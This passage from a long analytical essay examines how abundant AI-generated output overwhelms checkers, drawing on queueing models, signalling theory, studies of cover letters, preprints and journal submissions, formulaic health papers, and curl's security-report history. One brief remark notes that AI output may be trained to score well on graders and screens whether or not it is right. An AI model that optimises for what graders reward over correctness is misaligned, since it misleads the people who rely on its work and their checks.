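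Bańka and Chudziak confirmed the pattern with documents assembled from a public collection of factual claims whose correctness was already known. They used the known answers in place of a perfect checker, so the results matched the formula closely, as expected. They did not test real AI reports or human checkers.

The health officer's report has a hundred claims. If unsound reports of this kind contain two bad claims, checking five claims and finding no errors raises the officer's confidence that the report is sound from 50% to 53%. Reaching 80% takes 50 such checks, or about 19 hours if checking the full report takes 37.5.

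The predictive value falls much less if the number of bad claims grows with the document's length. When a fifth of an unsound document's claims are bad, it drops only from 82% to 76% as the document grows from 10 to 80 claims. Partial checks therefore work fairly well on long documents full of errors, but badly when only a few claims are wrong. More accurate AI models would make errors sparser and so harder to find by sampling. They would presumably also produce more documents with no errors, but the calculation omits that benefit because it assumes that half of all documents are sound.

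Random selection is another simplification. A skilled checker would start with the claims that the conclusion depends on and could learn far more from five checks. A hurried one might choose the five quickest and would then learn nothing about errors in the claims that take three hours each. A further assumption is that the checker recognises every bad claim they examine. If the checker misses 40% of those bad claims, the predictive value for the ten-claim document falls from 82% to 68%.

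### When the queue outgrows its reviewers

Now give the journal reviewers who can handle 100 submissions a month. It might seem safe as long as fewer than 100 arrive, but waiting times become very long before that limit. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard result from queueing theory for the average wait before work on an item begins:

average wait = *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) × (1 + *c*²)/2 × *t*.

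Here *ρ* is arrivals divided by capacity, and *t* is the average time per item, in this case a hundredth of a month. *c*² is the variance of that time divided by the square of its average, which measures how much the time varies from item to item. With *c*² = 1, which allows for many quick items and a few very slow ones, the middle factor equals 1.

| Arrivals per month | Average wait | Average number waiting |
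|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1.2 days | 3 |
| 90 | 2.7 days | 8 |
| 99 | 30 days | 98 |
| 110 | No stable average | Grows by about 10 a month |

When arrivals rise 24%, from 80 to 99 a month, the average wait becomes 25 times as long. Submissions arrive in bursts, which reviewers clear with their spare capacity, and that capacity falls from 20 items a month to one. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) reports that submissions to the preprint server arXiv rose by a similar proportion, 26.8%, in a year.

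The figures for 99 arrivals are long-run averages that would take many years of steady arrivals at that rate to reach. A brief surge does much less harm. When arrivals stay above capacity, the backlog keeps growing. With 200 arrivals a month, 1,200 submissions would be waiting after a year, and a new one would wait a year for review. The formula also assumes that reviewers never speed up, the journal recruits no more of them, and no author withdraws.

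Errors that reviewers miss can also lengthen the queue if they come back as repair work. In an example from Bartolucci and Vivo, doing a task by hand takes an hour on average, with little variation. Reviewing an AI draft takes half an hour, but 15% of the drafts later need repairs that average a little over two hours. AI cuts the average time per task to 51 minutes. But when one task arrives every two hours on average, the average wait rises from 33 to 42 minutes, because the occasional long repair delays every task behind it. When more than roughly three tasks arrive every four hours, the time saved matters more and AI shortens the wait.

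Reviewers can also avoid a backlog by checking less. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer who weighs the cost of delay against the cost of errors passes a draft unchecked if its chance of containing an error is below

*θ*/(*κK*),

where *θ* is the cost that an hour of review imposes on everyone waiting, *κ* is how quickly review finds errors, and *K* is the cost of an error that escapes. A longer queue raises *θ*, and so raises the risk that the reviewer will accept. In one of their numerical examples, risky drafts become more common and the cut-off rises from 11% to 33%. The reviewer then waves through drafts with almost a one-in-three chance of error, at a time when more drafts need attention.

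The numbers are illustrative, and real reviewers don't use equations to decide how to work. But the model shows how an overloaded office can look from outside as if it is working well, because it keeps processing items and the errors appear only later.

Reviewers can also save time by considering who the author is. A reader in Kuhle's model gains *V* from using a correct paper, loses *D* from using a wrong one and spends effort worth *c* on checking. The reader ignores authors whose papers are right less often than *c*/*V*, trusts authors whose papers are right more often than 1 − *c*/*D*, and checks those in between. If *V* = 1, *D* = 2 and *c* = 0.2, readers check every author whose papers are right between 20% and 90% of the time. If growing demands on their attention raise *c* to 0.6, they check only those between 60% and 70%, so they ignore newcomers and trust established authors without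 checking.

Kuhle cites an experiment in which 23% of referees recommended rejecting a paper when they saw only its Nobel laureate co-author's name, and 65% did when they saw only a junior co-author's name. This shows that referees already rely on reputation, but it doesn't show whether they rely on it more when they are busy.

### Screening before verification

A community with a small checking budget can still do well if it chooses carefully what to check. It can begin with screening, a cheap and error-prone first look that decides which items receive full verification. You (2026), in *Epistemic Throughput*, derives an upper limit on what this can achieve:

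gain ≤ *I* × *B* × (*p* + 0.59 × √(*JK*/*B*)).

The gain is the total reduction in readers' uncertainty, in bits. The other symbols are:

- *K*, the number of items that people or software screen;
- *B*, the number of items that then receive full verification;
- *p*, the share of screened items that are informative, meaning that verifying them would teach readers something about the question;
- *J*, the quality of the screen, or how many bits its score reveals on average about whether an item is informative;
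- *I*, the number of bits that readers learn from verifying one informative item.

The part in brackets is a ceiling on the hit rate, the share of verified items that are informative. Suppose a group can screen 10,000 items but verify only 100, and 1% are informative. Choosing the 100 at random would turn up one informative item. With a very weak screen, *J* = 0.001 bits, the ceiling rises to about 20 in 100. It rises this much because the group can pick from a pool a hundred times larger than the number it can verify.

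You shows that getting near the ceiling depends on how often the screen gives exceptionally high scores. If the scores for weak work follow a bell curve, enlarging the pool brings only slow gains, because the best scores aren't much higher than the good ones. A large pool is much more valuable if the screen occasionally gives extreme scores.

The next table gives the average number of informative items among 100 full checks when scores follow bell curves. The weak screen, the one just described, scores informative items about 0.37 standard deviations higher than the rest, and the good screen scores them two standard deviations higher.

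| Items screened | Informative items among them | Found with no screen | Found with the weak screen | Found with the good screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 1 | 2.5 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 4 | 93 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 4 |

In the second row, quick screening makes up for a small checking budget, and the added volume helps, because the screen is good and informative items have multiplied along with everything else. In the third row, all the additional items are worthless, and the same screen finds 4 informative items instead of 32.

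Whether even 93 is enough depends on the purpose. It is enough for a reader who wants a few sound studies on a topic, but a software security team that must not miss a genuine flaw has to worry about the thousands of informative items that nobody verified.

Arbuzov and colleagues simulated a conference that screens in this way. For every 1,000 submissions, an automated check turns back 200, authors who submitted other papers rank short summaries of the remaining 800, and the top 300 receive full reviews. This took 3,400 expert hours instead of 6,000. The simulated conference accepted 95.5% of the papers ranked between the top 3% and the top 10%, compared with 74% under the current system.

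But the simulation assumes that a summary reveals a paper's quality as well as the full text does, and it defines quality as whatever readers tend to agree on. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that an unsound paper can rank well on its summary. Slop is likely to benefit from this, since by definition it looks competent on a quick reading.

You's result has a similar limitation. The formula treats *J* as fixed, which assumes that nobody adapts their work to the screen. Once producers learn which features earn a high score, they can add them to worthless items, and *J* shrinks towards zero. A hundred worthless items written to top the ranking would use up all 100 full checks. You notes that real producers may seek attention rather than accuracy and that adversaries can imitate the features a screen looks for.

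This could happen even without anyone intending it. Training already favours whatever graders reward, so if a screen selects for the same things, AI output will tend to score well whether or not the output is right.

### What if nobody has to read it?

All these models assume that somebody looks at the extra documents. *Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) begins its case against alarm by disputing this. It argues that misinformation was already plentiful and easy to produce before generative AI, yet most people saw very little of it. A small group of very active users consumed most of it, usually because they distrusted institutions or were strong partisans. Attention is finite, so if AI increases supply without increasing demand, most of the new material will go unseen.

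Experience since then has given them some support. Simon and Altay's *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025) reviewed the 2024 elections and concluded that AI did not have the large effects many people had predicted. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* found that half of the recorded uses of AI weren't deceptive, and that people could have made the deceptive content cheaply without AI.

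Others agree that there was no catastrophe but are less reassured by it. Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, warn against mistaking the outcome for stability. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* stresses that the alarming predictions had little evidence behind them, and argues that researchers still have little information to work with.

The argument from demand is strong for open feeds, such as social media and video sites, where people can ignore almost everything and a million unread posts don't burden them. But it mainly concerns political misinformation in rich democracies. Simon, Altay and Mercier mostly set aside accidental AI errors, although they say they see no clear way for well-meaning users' mistakes to become a serious danger to society.

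Far more people look for expert analysis than for false claims about an election. The health officer asks for a report, and many others want a quick answer to a medical, legal or policy question. A plausible wrong answer meets that demand as readily as a right one.

People who can ignore an item may also accept it without checking. *PA-User* (Zerhoudi, 2026) simulated people using a question-and-answer service who could accept, check or discard each result. They checked 70.2% of results when their effort was unlimited, and 34.5% when it was limited and recovered between sessions. Zerhoudi programmed them to accept a result if they wanted to check it but had too little effort left, so the simulation illustrates the risk but doesn't show how often real people do this.

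The argument is weakest where someone must review every submission. A court has to deal with each filing, a journal has to answer each author, and a software team that ignores a security report may be ignoring a real flaw. A worthless document takes up time even if nobody believes it, because someone has to establish that it is worthless.

*Desk Rejection Decisions* describes how one journal's move from subscriptions to open access exposed its editors to the volume of submissions. Under the subscription model, a quota sometimes let them send as few as 3–10% of expected submissions to reviewers, so they picked the most promising. After the move, an editor had to decide on every submission. Authors usually send a rejected paper to another journal, which the editors estimate may double or triple the reviewing burden on researchers.

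People who manage a queue can limit what they read, much as readers of a feed do, by capping submissions, choosing items at random or ignoring unknown senders. This protects their time, but unless they can tell sound items from slop with little effort, they will turn away both. If the journal with 10,000 submissions and 300 sound papers chose 1,000 at random for review, about 270 of the sound papers would go unread.

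## How good writing stops being a sign of good work

Editors who can't check everything need a fast way to guess which papers deserve their time. Many have relied on quality signals such as fluent prose and tidy figures. Readers treat these visible features as evidence of sound work because they used to be hard to produce. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues that polished writing at least suggested an author had spent time thinking about the presentation. AI agents now write fluently by default, even when the results are thin.

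### When a signal carries information

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained why employers might value a degree even if it taught nothing useful. Employers can't observe ability directly, but they can infer it from a degree if able students find one fairly easy to earn and other students find it too hard to be worth the trouble.

Suppose 300 careful and 700 careless researchers each submit a paper, and each would work up to ten days to get it a serious reading. Making a paper fluent and well organised takes a careful researcher four days and a careless one fifteen, because the careless one would first have to understand the material properly. Only the careful researchers find polishing worthwhile, so a reader who sees a polished paper can be sure that its author was careful.

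Then AI cuts both polishing times by 90%, to 0.4 days and 1.5 days. Everyone now polishes, so a polished paper has a 30% chance of coming from a careful author, the same as a paper picked at random. If only half of the careless researchers used AI, the figure would be 46%. None of the careless researchers has to intend deception. They may believe their results and just want them to read well.

Polishing a paper still takes careless researchers almost four times as much effort as careful ones. But polish separates the two groups only when the reward is worth the effort for careful researchers and not for careless ones, and it is now worth the effort for both. Readers could tell the groups apart again by demanding ten times as much polish, but papers can't be polished that much. Readers could also demand longer papers with more appendices, but AI can write those too, and readers would have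 to get through them.

In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright (2026) show mathematically that AI can make a pitch a better sign of the writer's expertise if it helps experts much more than non-experts. They then had job candidates and entrepreneurs write pitches with and without ChatGPT, and asked employers and investors to judge the writers' expertise, which the researchers already knew. Access to ChatGPT increased the evaluators' errors by 4–9% on average, because it made the pitches better but more alike. For writers from non-English-speaking countries, however, ChatGPT helped the experts more, and the evaluators' judgements became more accurate.

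### Cover letters before and after ChatGPT

Hiring is a cleaner test than publishing because employers eventually find out whether a worker did the job. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted on Freelancer.com between January 2021 and July 2024. Workers sent 2.7 million applications, each with a price and a short written proposal. Galdin and Silbert had a language model score the proposals from 0 to 18, mostly on how closely they addressed the job, and gave near-copies of a worker's other proposals no credit for tailoring.

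Before ChatGPT, raising a proposal's score by one standard deviation improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, on jobs where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to prefer better proposals, since each extra point went with a 1.7 percentage point higher chance that the hired worker would finish the job with a five-star rating. This link seems to have come largely from effort, which Galdin and Silbert measured as the time between opening the job post and applying. Workers who took longer wrote better proposals and did better work, although the average time was only a minute and a half.

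By the spring and summer of 2024, the higher score was worth only $15 and no longer predicted a five-star result. Proposals from the platform's AI writing tool averaged 11.9 points, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT. Users of the tool who spent more time on a proposal tended to get lower scores. Scores varied more than before, but the differences no longer helped employers pick a good worker.

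Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied that tool's April 2023 launch more closely, using 5.8 million bids for 114,244 jobs over eight months. They measured tailoring by keyword overlap between the letter and the job post. After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks (private messages from an employer) fell by 52%. It fell by 70% for letters that workers wrote with the tool and by 36% for letters they wrote without it. Some of the workers who didn't use the tool may have used ChatGPT instead, but the result suggests that workers who tailored their letters by hand also lost some of the benefit.

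### What happened to manuscripts

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, examined 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. To detect AI use, they compared the wording of each abstract with human abstracts from before 2023 and with versions rewritten by GPT-3.5. Once authors showed signs of using AI, their output rose by 36% to 60%, depending on the preprint server, relative to similar authors who showed no such signs.

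To measure how complex the writing was, Kusumegi and colleagues reversed a standard readability score, Flesch Reading Ease:

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word).

Longer sentences and words lower the readability score, so a lower score means more complex writing. The researchers used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024 as a proxy for the quality of preprints from 2023 onwards. More complex writing went with a better chance of publication among papers with no sign of AI, but a worse chance among papers with signs of it. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference, showed the same reversal.

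Complex prose is a bad sign in papers that involved AI but a good sign in others, so an editor who doesn't know which papers involved AI can't easily use it to judge quality. These are only correlations, and authors with weaker results may be more likely to use AI. The detection method almost certainly misses people who edit AI text heavily, and publication within 18 months is a rough measure of quality.

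In *More Versus Better* (2026), Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, who served as the AI task force of the management journal Organization Science, used the journal's internal records to analyse 6,957 first submissions and 10,389 reviews from January 2021 to February 2026. They report that submissions rose 42% after ChatGPT's release. They compared January 2022 to November 2023 with the same months two years later, so the "before" period includes a full year in which authors already had ChatGPT. The average abstract also became harder to read, with a Flesch readability score 1.28 standard deviations lower in January 2026 than five years earlier.

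The table shows what happened to papers submitted after ChatGPT's release. The AI score, from the commercial detector Pangram, estimates how much of an abstract's writing reflects AI use.

| AI score | Submissions | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Above 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

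These figures are evidence against the idea that good and bad documents look alike on a quick reading. Editors rejected most of the heavily AI-written papers before any reviewer saw them, probably without knowing that AI had written them. But the journal needed many more people to do this, going from six deputy editors to eleven and from about 30 active senior editors to 60. Some deputy editors now handle more than 250 manuscripts a year.

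The editors' decisions are also the only measure of quality here, since nobody independently checked whether the rejected papers were unsound. Poor prose doesn't fully explain the rejections, because a high AI score still predicted rejection among papers with equally readable abstracts. But when Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, the AI score was no longer a statistically significant predictor of rejection, possibly because authors who submit weaker papers use AI more.

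These findings all depend on the detector, Pangram. In an independent test, it wrongly flagged fewer than one in 1,000 human texts and missed between 0.5% and 3.8% of AI texts. It also correctly classed nearly all of the journal's abstracts from before ChatGPT as human. However, it can't detect AI use in data analysis, or distinguish an author who used AI to describe sound results from one who used it to cover up weak ones. In a check of 230 full manuscripts, abstracts were a fair guide to the rest of the paper on average, but often not for individual papers.

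The two studies of manuscripts also found opposite relationships between readability and success. Human-written preprints with harder prose were more likely to be published, whereas submissions to Organization Science with easier prose were rejected less often. At Organization Science, though, a one-standard-deviation improvement in readability lowered the chance of rejection without review by only two or three percentage points.

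Editors rely on reviews as well as manuscripts, and more than 30% of the journal's reviews now show some AI use. Gartenberg and colleagues compared reviews of the same manuscript while allowing for each reviewer's usual habits. Reviews with more AI-written text were much harder to read and focused more on theory and less on data. These reviews had no detectable effect on decisions, perhaps because editors ignored them.

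### From prose to reputation

Readers who stop trusting the writing may look at the writer instead. On Freelancer.com, Cui and colleagues found that the link between callbacks and workers' reputation scores, which summarise their past work and reviews, grew by 22% after the AI tool arrived. The link with final job offers didn't change noticeably. Kusumegi and colleagues expect a similar shift in science, with editors relying more on authors' names and institutions, but they did not measure whether this happens.

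Even on Freelancer.com, it is only an inference that newcomers lose out. Cui and colleagues think it likely, but they found no change in overall hiring, pay or job completion. When Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which proposals reveal nothing about workers' ability, the ablest fifth of workers were hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. This was partly because reputation and other visible characteristics accounted for only about 3% of the differences in ability. Employers in the simulation were hardly worse off because they paid lower wages, but a health department that relies on a bad analysis has no such saving to offset the harm.

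If careful authors get too little credit, they may stop contributing. George Akerlof described this process in the used-car market in 1970. Buyers who can't tell good cars from "lemons" will pay only what an average car is worth, so owners of good cars keep them off the market. The average car gets worse, the price falls, and more owners of decent cars withdraw.

Suppose a field has 100 careful authors, whose work is always sound, and 100 careless ones, whose work never is. Readers can't tell sound papers from unsound ones, so they give every paper ten points of credit times the share of papers that are sound. Careless authors always stay, because their papers take no effort. Each careful author quits if the credit per paper falls below some minimum, and these minimums are spread evenly from zero to ten points.

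At first each paper earns five points, so half of the careful authors leave. The 50 who remain write a third of the papers, so the credit per paper falls to 3.3 points and another 17 leave. This continues until almost no careful authors remain. If there were only 50 careless authors at the start, careful authors would stop leaving once 50 of them were left. Slop can therefore drive out some good work without destroying a field, depending on how much slop there is.

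There is little evidence for this last step. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites a study of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. After the site banned AI-generated content, answers became longer and showed more signs of expertise, but participation fell. This finding is about the ban and doesn't show whether experts had been leaving because of AI answers. Gartenberg and colleagues say the best reviewers and editors might withdraw, but so far their journal has managed to recruit more editors. Unpaid reviewers can leave more easily than authors whose careers depend on publishing.

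Readers could look for other signals instead. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, a 2026 post on a statistics blog, warns that authors learn to display whatever readers reward. After many published results in psychology and other fields did not hold up when repeated, reformers promoted habits such as registering a study's plan in advance. The post argues that requiring such habits of every study leads authors to focus on displaying rigour and neglect unrewarded work, such as better theory. *greCAPTCHA* (2026) proposes assessing whether authors understand their own papers. That fits Spence's condition better, since authors who did the work already have that understanding and others would have to acquire it.

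### Is human authorship evidence?

In July 2026 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argued, in a post quoted in Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy*, that philosophy journals should reject AI-written papers. He accepts that a sound argument is sound whoever wrote it. But readers have limited time and expertise, so they also need evidence about how good the evidence is. He says that knowing an expert wrote a text gives them some of that evidence, even if an AI system could have produced the same words. Experts' choice of words reflects knowledge they may not be aware of having, whereas people who approve an AI draft can easily accept wording they would never have chosen.

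Some commenters on Daily Nous said they used to assume that a difficult passage would make sense if they worked at it, but they no longer assume this about AI text. If that loss of trust spreads to human writing, it will hurt authors whose work is both difficult and sound.

Another commenter, Dale Miller, objected that publication in a leading journal is such strong evidence of quality that authorship hardly matters any more. Whether he is right depends on how accurate the journal's reviewers are. Suppose 30% of expert-written submissions are sound, but only 10% of AI-written ones. If passing review multiplies the odds of soundness by four, as at the hypothetical journal with 1,000 submissions, then 63% of published expert-written papers are sound, compared with 31% of AI-written ones, so authorship still matters a great deal. If passing review multiplied the odds by 1,000, the figures would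 be 99.8% and 99.1%, and authorship would hardly matter.

The example assumes that experts write sound papers more often than AI does. Schwitzgebel claims that experts think better than language models, but that may not last, and readers can infer little from it about a human author they have never heard of. Matthew Braham asked in the comments whether an AI solution to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, would not be worth reading. But a computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean, so readers can trust it without knowing who wrote it. Philosophers have no comparable check, so evidence about the author is more useful to them.

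Enforcing the rule is harder than justifying it. Eli Alshanetsky pointed out that journals have no public way to verify that a human wrote a paper, so they would have to rely on authors' word and editors' hunches, both of which favour people the editors already trust. By Spence's reasoning, a statement that "a human wrote this" carries little information if making it falsely takes almost no effort or risk. Schwitzgebel's argument is therefore a good reason to read a respected colleague's email before an AI-written one, but a weaker reason for a rule at a journal where reviewers don't know who wrote the papers.

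### Who gains when fluency stops counting

Fluency was never a fair test of research. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review of how well people recognise AI content, notes that applicants who could afford professional editing had an advantage long before generative AI. Cheap AI writing help may narrow that gap, especially for people working in a second language. Some readers looked past fluency even before ChatGPT. Employers on Freelancer.com paid more for tailored proposals, but not significantly more for ones that were merely relevant, professional and grammatical.

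The rise in output among AI users also suggests that language had been holding some researchers back. Kusumegi and colleagues estimated that output rose 43% to 89% for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, and 24% to 46% for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. Names are an imperfect guide to first language, and an increase in the number of papers doesn't necessarily mean their quality improved.

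Organization Science's rate of rejection without review was about 32 percentage points higher for teams based entirely outside English-speaking countries than for other teams, after allowing for readability and AI use. The gap was just as large among papers with high AI scores, so AI has not visibly closed it. Topic, theory and methods may explain much of the gap, and AI can't fix those by improving the English.

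A researcher in Hanoi with sound results and awkward English would gain if editors stopped judging the prose and read the methods instead. But the same researcher could end up worse off if editors relied on the university's name, because AI can correct a paper's English but not its author's affiliation.

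## What has happened in science, software security, courts and mathematics

When readers can no longer tell from its polish whether work is sound, somebody has to check it, and the effort this takes varies enormously. A lawyer can look up a cited case in a few minutes, but software maintainers may need hours to decide whether a reported security flaw is real. Finding out whether low vitamin levels cause depression could take years, while a computer can confirm a formal proof without expert judgement. AI has increased output in all four settings, with very different results.

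### Science: more papers, but how many are wrong?

Arbuzov and colleagues calculated 184,000 hours of reviewing for NeurIPS 2026, which implies about 30,700 submitted papers. The conference counted 10,411 submissions in 2022, when the deadline fell six months before ChatGPT's release, so submissions grew by about 31% a year from 2022 to 2026. But they had also grown by about 33% a year between 2014 and 2020, from 1,678 to roughly 9,500, before authors had chatbots to help. Growth then slowed to about 5% a year until 2022. AI tools may have sped it up again, but so may the money and students that AI's success has drawn into the field.

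ICLR received about 19,000 papers for its 2026 conference, up from roughly 7,200 two years earlier. *Flooded Zones Part 1* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) quotes an analysis of those papers by Pangram, the company whose detector Gartenberg and colleagues used. Pangram classed 61% of the papers as mostly human-written and found that 9% had more than half AI text. That 9% is about 1,700 papers, while submissions grew by nearly 12,000. If the detector is right, papers written mostly by AI account for no more than about 15% of the growth. AI could still have contributed far more by writing code and running experiments, which a text detector can't measure.

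Nee and colleagues tried to separate the growth of mathematics on arXiv from the growth of other fields. Submissions across arXiv rose 27%, from 181,595 in the first eight months of 2025 to 230,322 in the same months of 2026, while listings in mathematics rose 33.5%. To estimate how many mathematics papers would have appeared if nothing unusual had happened, the researchers used a weighted average of 18 other fields that had tracked mathematics closely since 2018. This estimate was within 2% of the actual total in each year from 2022 to 2025. For early 2026 it predicted 42,113 papers, but mathematicians posted 47,127, which is 11.9% more. Other reasonable choices of fields and starting years gave an excess of 9.6% to 14.9%.

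Something specific to mathematics seems to have happened in 2026, and the timing fits AI's rapid progress in the subject. But 11.9% isn't AI's share of the papers, because researchers in the comparison fields use AI too, and the method cancels out any effect AI had on all the fields alike. The result could also be a coincidence. Of the 15 fields that Nee and colleagues could test this way, mathematics departed furthest from its prediction, which would happen by chance one time in 15.

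The number of people posting mathematics papers rose 17%, half as fast as the number of papers. The number of authors with at least ten papers in eight months rose from 107 to 289, and the highest total under one name was 44, compared with 20 a year earlier. Some of these names may be shared by several people.

Long before chatbots, researchers had reasons to publish as much as they could. Nee and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of articles published worldwide each year rose from 1.92 million in 2016 to 2.82 million in 2022. Journals were also already short of referees. Roy Perlis, who edits a medical journal on AI, told Undark in *Will AI Help or Hinder Scientific Publishing?* that referees had been harder to recruit since the pandemic.

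These counts don't show how many papers are wrong, and arXiv's moderators can't easily tell either. Paul Ginsparg, the physicist who co-founded arXiv, says AI slop often can't be recognised from the abstract, or even by skimming the whole paper (quoted in DSHR's Blog). The server has since capped how much one person can submit (Jones, 2026, *How can research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?*).

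### Health papers made to a formula

The best evidence of bad papers comes from health research, where public data make some kinds of paper very easy to produce. The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) publishes data from interviews and physical exams of thousands of Americans. An author can pick one possible cause, such as a vitamin level, and one condition, such as depression, run a standard calculation to test whether the two are correlated, and write up the result if it is statistically significant.

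In *Explosion of formulaic research articles*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) found 341 formulaic papers in 147 journals. About four came out each year between 2014 and 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to early October.

This recipe is bound to produce false findings. With 100 possible causes and 100 conditions, authors can test 10,000 pairs. At the usual 5% threshold, about 500 pairs would look significant even if none were linked. Each paper reports a single pair, so its readers can't see how many others were tested without a significant result.

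Suchak and colleagues applied a standard correction for the number of tests to 28 of the papers, all about depression. Only 13 of the findings remained significant. The evidence for the other 15 is much weaker than it looked, though they aren't necessarily false. A referee could hardly have discovered this from one manuscript, because the correction depends on the whole set.

The study doesn't show that AI wrote any of these papers. The rise began in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only in the last weeks of that year. Of the 316 papers published from 2021 onwards, 292 had first authors based in China, where many hospitals have tied doctors' promotion to publications. Paper mills, which sell authorship of ready-made papers, are also older than chatbots. AI probably sped up an existing trade. It can also reword the same template each time, which makes copies harder to spot.

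Other public data can be used in the same way. Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, reported surges in papers based on several data sources, including the Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates the toll of 371 diseases and injuries in 204 countries and territories. Authors could write some 75,000 papers from that study by describing one disease in one place each time. Even if they copied every figure correctly, readers would learn nothing that isn't in the original tables, and checking the papers for errors wouldn't reveal this problem.

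Some scientists also report a growing backlog at an earlier stage, before anyone writes a paper. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK, who said on average that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. These are rough impressions, and an untested hypothesis isn't an error, but the answers suggest that AI has sped up producing ideas more than testing them. The scientists who produce these ideas also have to test them, so they can at least decide which are worth the effort.

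### Software security: from slop to a flood of real bugs

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with an estimated thirty billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and much else. When outsiders think they have found a security flaw in it, they report it to a small team of maintainers. The lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has written about those reports for years, so curl offers an unusually complete record of what AI did to one group of checkers.

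In 2019 curl started a bug bounty, which paid rewards for reports of real vulnerabilities. Over the next five and a half years it received 477 reports, of which 73, about 15%, proved real (Stenberg, *Dropping some TLS laggards*, 2025). Then the number of AI-written reports rose sharply, and the share of all reports that proved real fell below 5% in 2025 (Stenberg, *curl security moves again*, 2026). In one week that December, twelve reports arrived through HackerOne, the platform that ran the bounty, and the team confirmed none of them. Stenberg complained in his weekly email of December 20, 2025 that he seemed to have done nothing all week but deal with reports.

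Other projects were less affected. HackerOne's figures showed that reports to Ruby, Node and Rails, which also paid bounties, had stayed flat or fallen slightly. Even within curl, the trouble was confined to security reports. Stenberg says AI slop hadn't been a problem in the code changes that outsiders propose, which about 200 automatic jobs test before a maintainer needs to spend any time on them. No comparable test exists for a prose description of a flaw, so a person has to work out what it claims and whether the claim is true.

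Stenberg first asked reporters to declare their use of AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports, according to LWN, a news site about free software. Banned users could open new accounts, and public shaming helped only a little. At the end of January 2026 curl stopped paying for reports.

By April the slop had almost disappeared. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that 15–16% of reports were now real vulnerabilities, as in the years before AI, and that many more described ordinary bugs. Nearly all the reporters were using AI. But reports were also arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. For every 100 reports the team received that year, of which fewer than five were real vulnerabilities, it now received about 200, of which about 31 were real.

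This was good for curl's users but harder on its maintainers. The team can close a made-up report once someone shows that it is made up. If the flaw is real, they must also judge how serious it is, write a fix, find out when the mistake entered the code and publish a detailed warning. In May, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *curl up 2026 summary* that more than one report was arriving each day, four to five times the rate in 2024. He was spending almost all his working days on them and worried about his colleagues' health.

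AI did make part of the job easier, since reports now often include a working demonstration of the flaw, which used to take a human reporter considerable effort. But the reports also run to hundreds of lines, and AI systems still struggle to tell a vulnerability from an ordinary bug. When Anthropic's Mythos model examined curl in May 2026, its report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Several people spent hours checking them and agreed that one was a vulnerability.

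A larger scan followed in November. OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that looks for flaws in open-source software, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Number |
|---|---|
| Real vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The report that was completely wrong recommended a change that would have created the flaw it warned about. Of the scanner's 45 findings, 41 pointed to a real problem, but someone who trusted it for that reason and made the change would have made curl less safe. The share of findings that were real vulnerabilities was low partly because the team had adopted a stricter standard and begun to treat far-fetched problems as ordinary bugs.

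To cope, the maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) calls this possibly the project's best decision in a long while. He says no emergency came up, although he couldn't rule out that attackers had benefited. From late October, the team asked people to report minor flaws in public so that others could help. Stenberg accepts that attackers will see those flaws slightly earlier.

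The maintainers could not ignore the flood of reports. In the autumn, one revealed a high-severity flaw, the first since 2023, and they brought forward a release to fix it. By November they had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, compared with nine published in all of 2025. Stenberg no longer calls these reports slop, because most are accurate. The curl team has therefore had two separate problems. Slop wasted its time in 2025, and in 2026 mostly useful reports took up even more of it.

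### Courts: fake cases that anyone could look up

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier decisions, and each citation includes the exact place to find the decision. Checking whether the decision exists takes a few minutes and requires no opinion about who should win. Invented cases have still reached judges, so easy checking is not enough to keep slop out.

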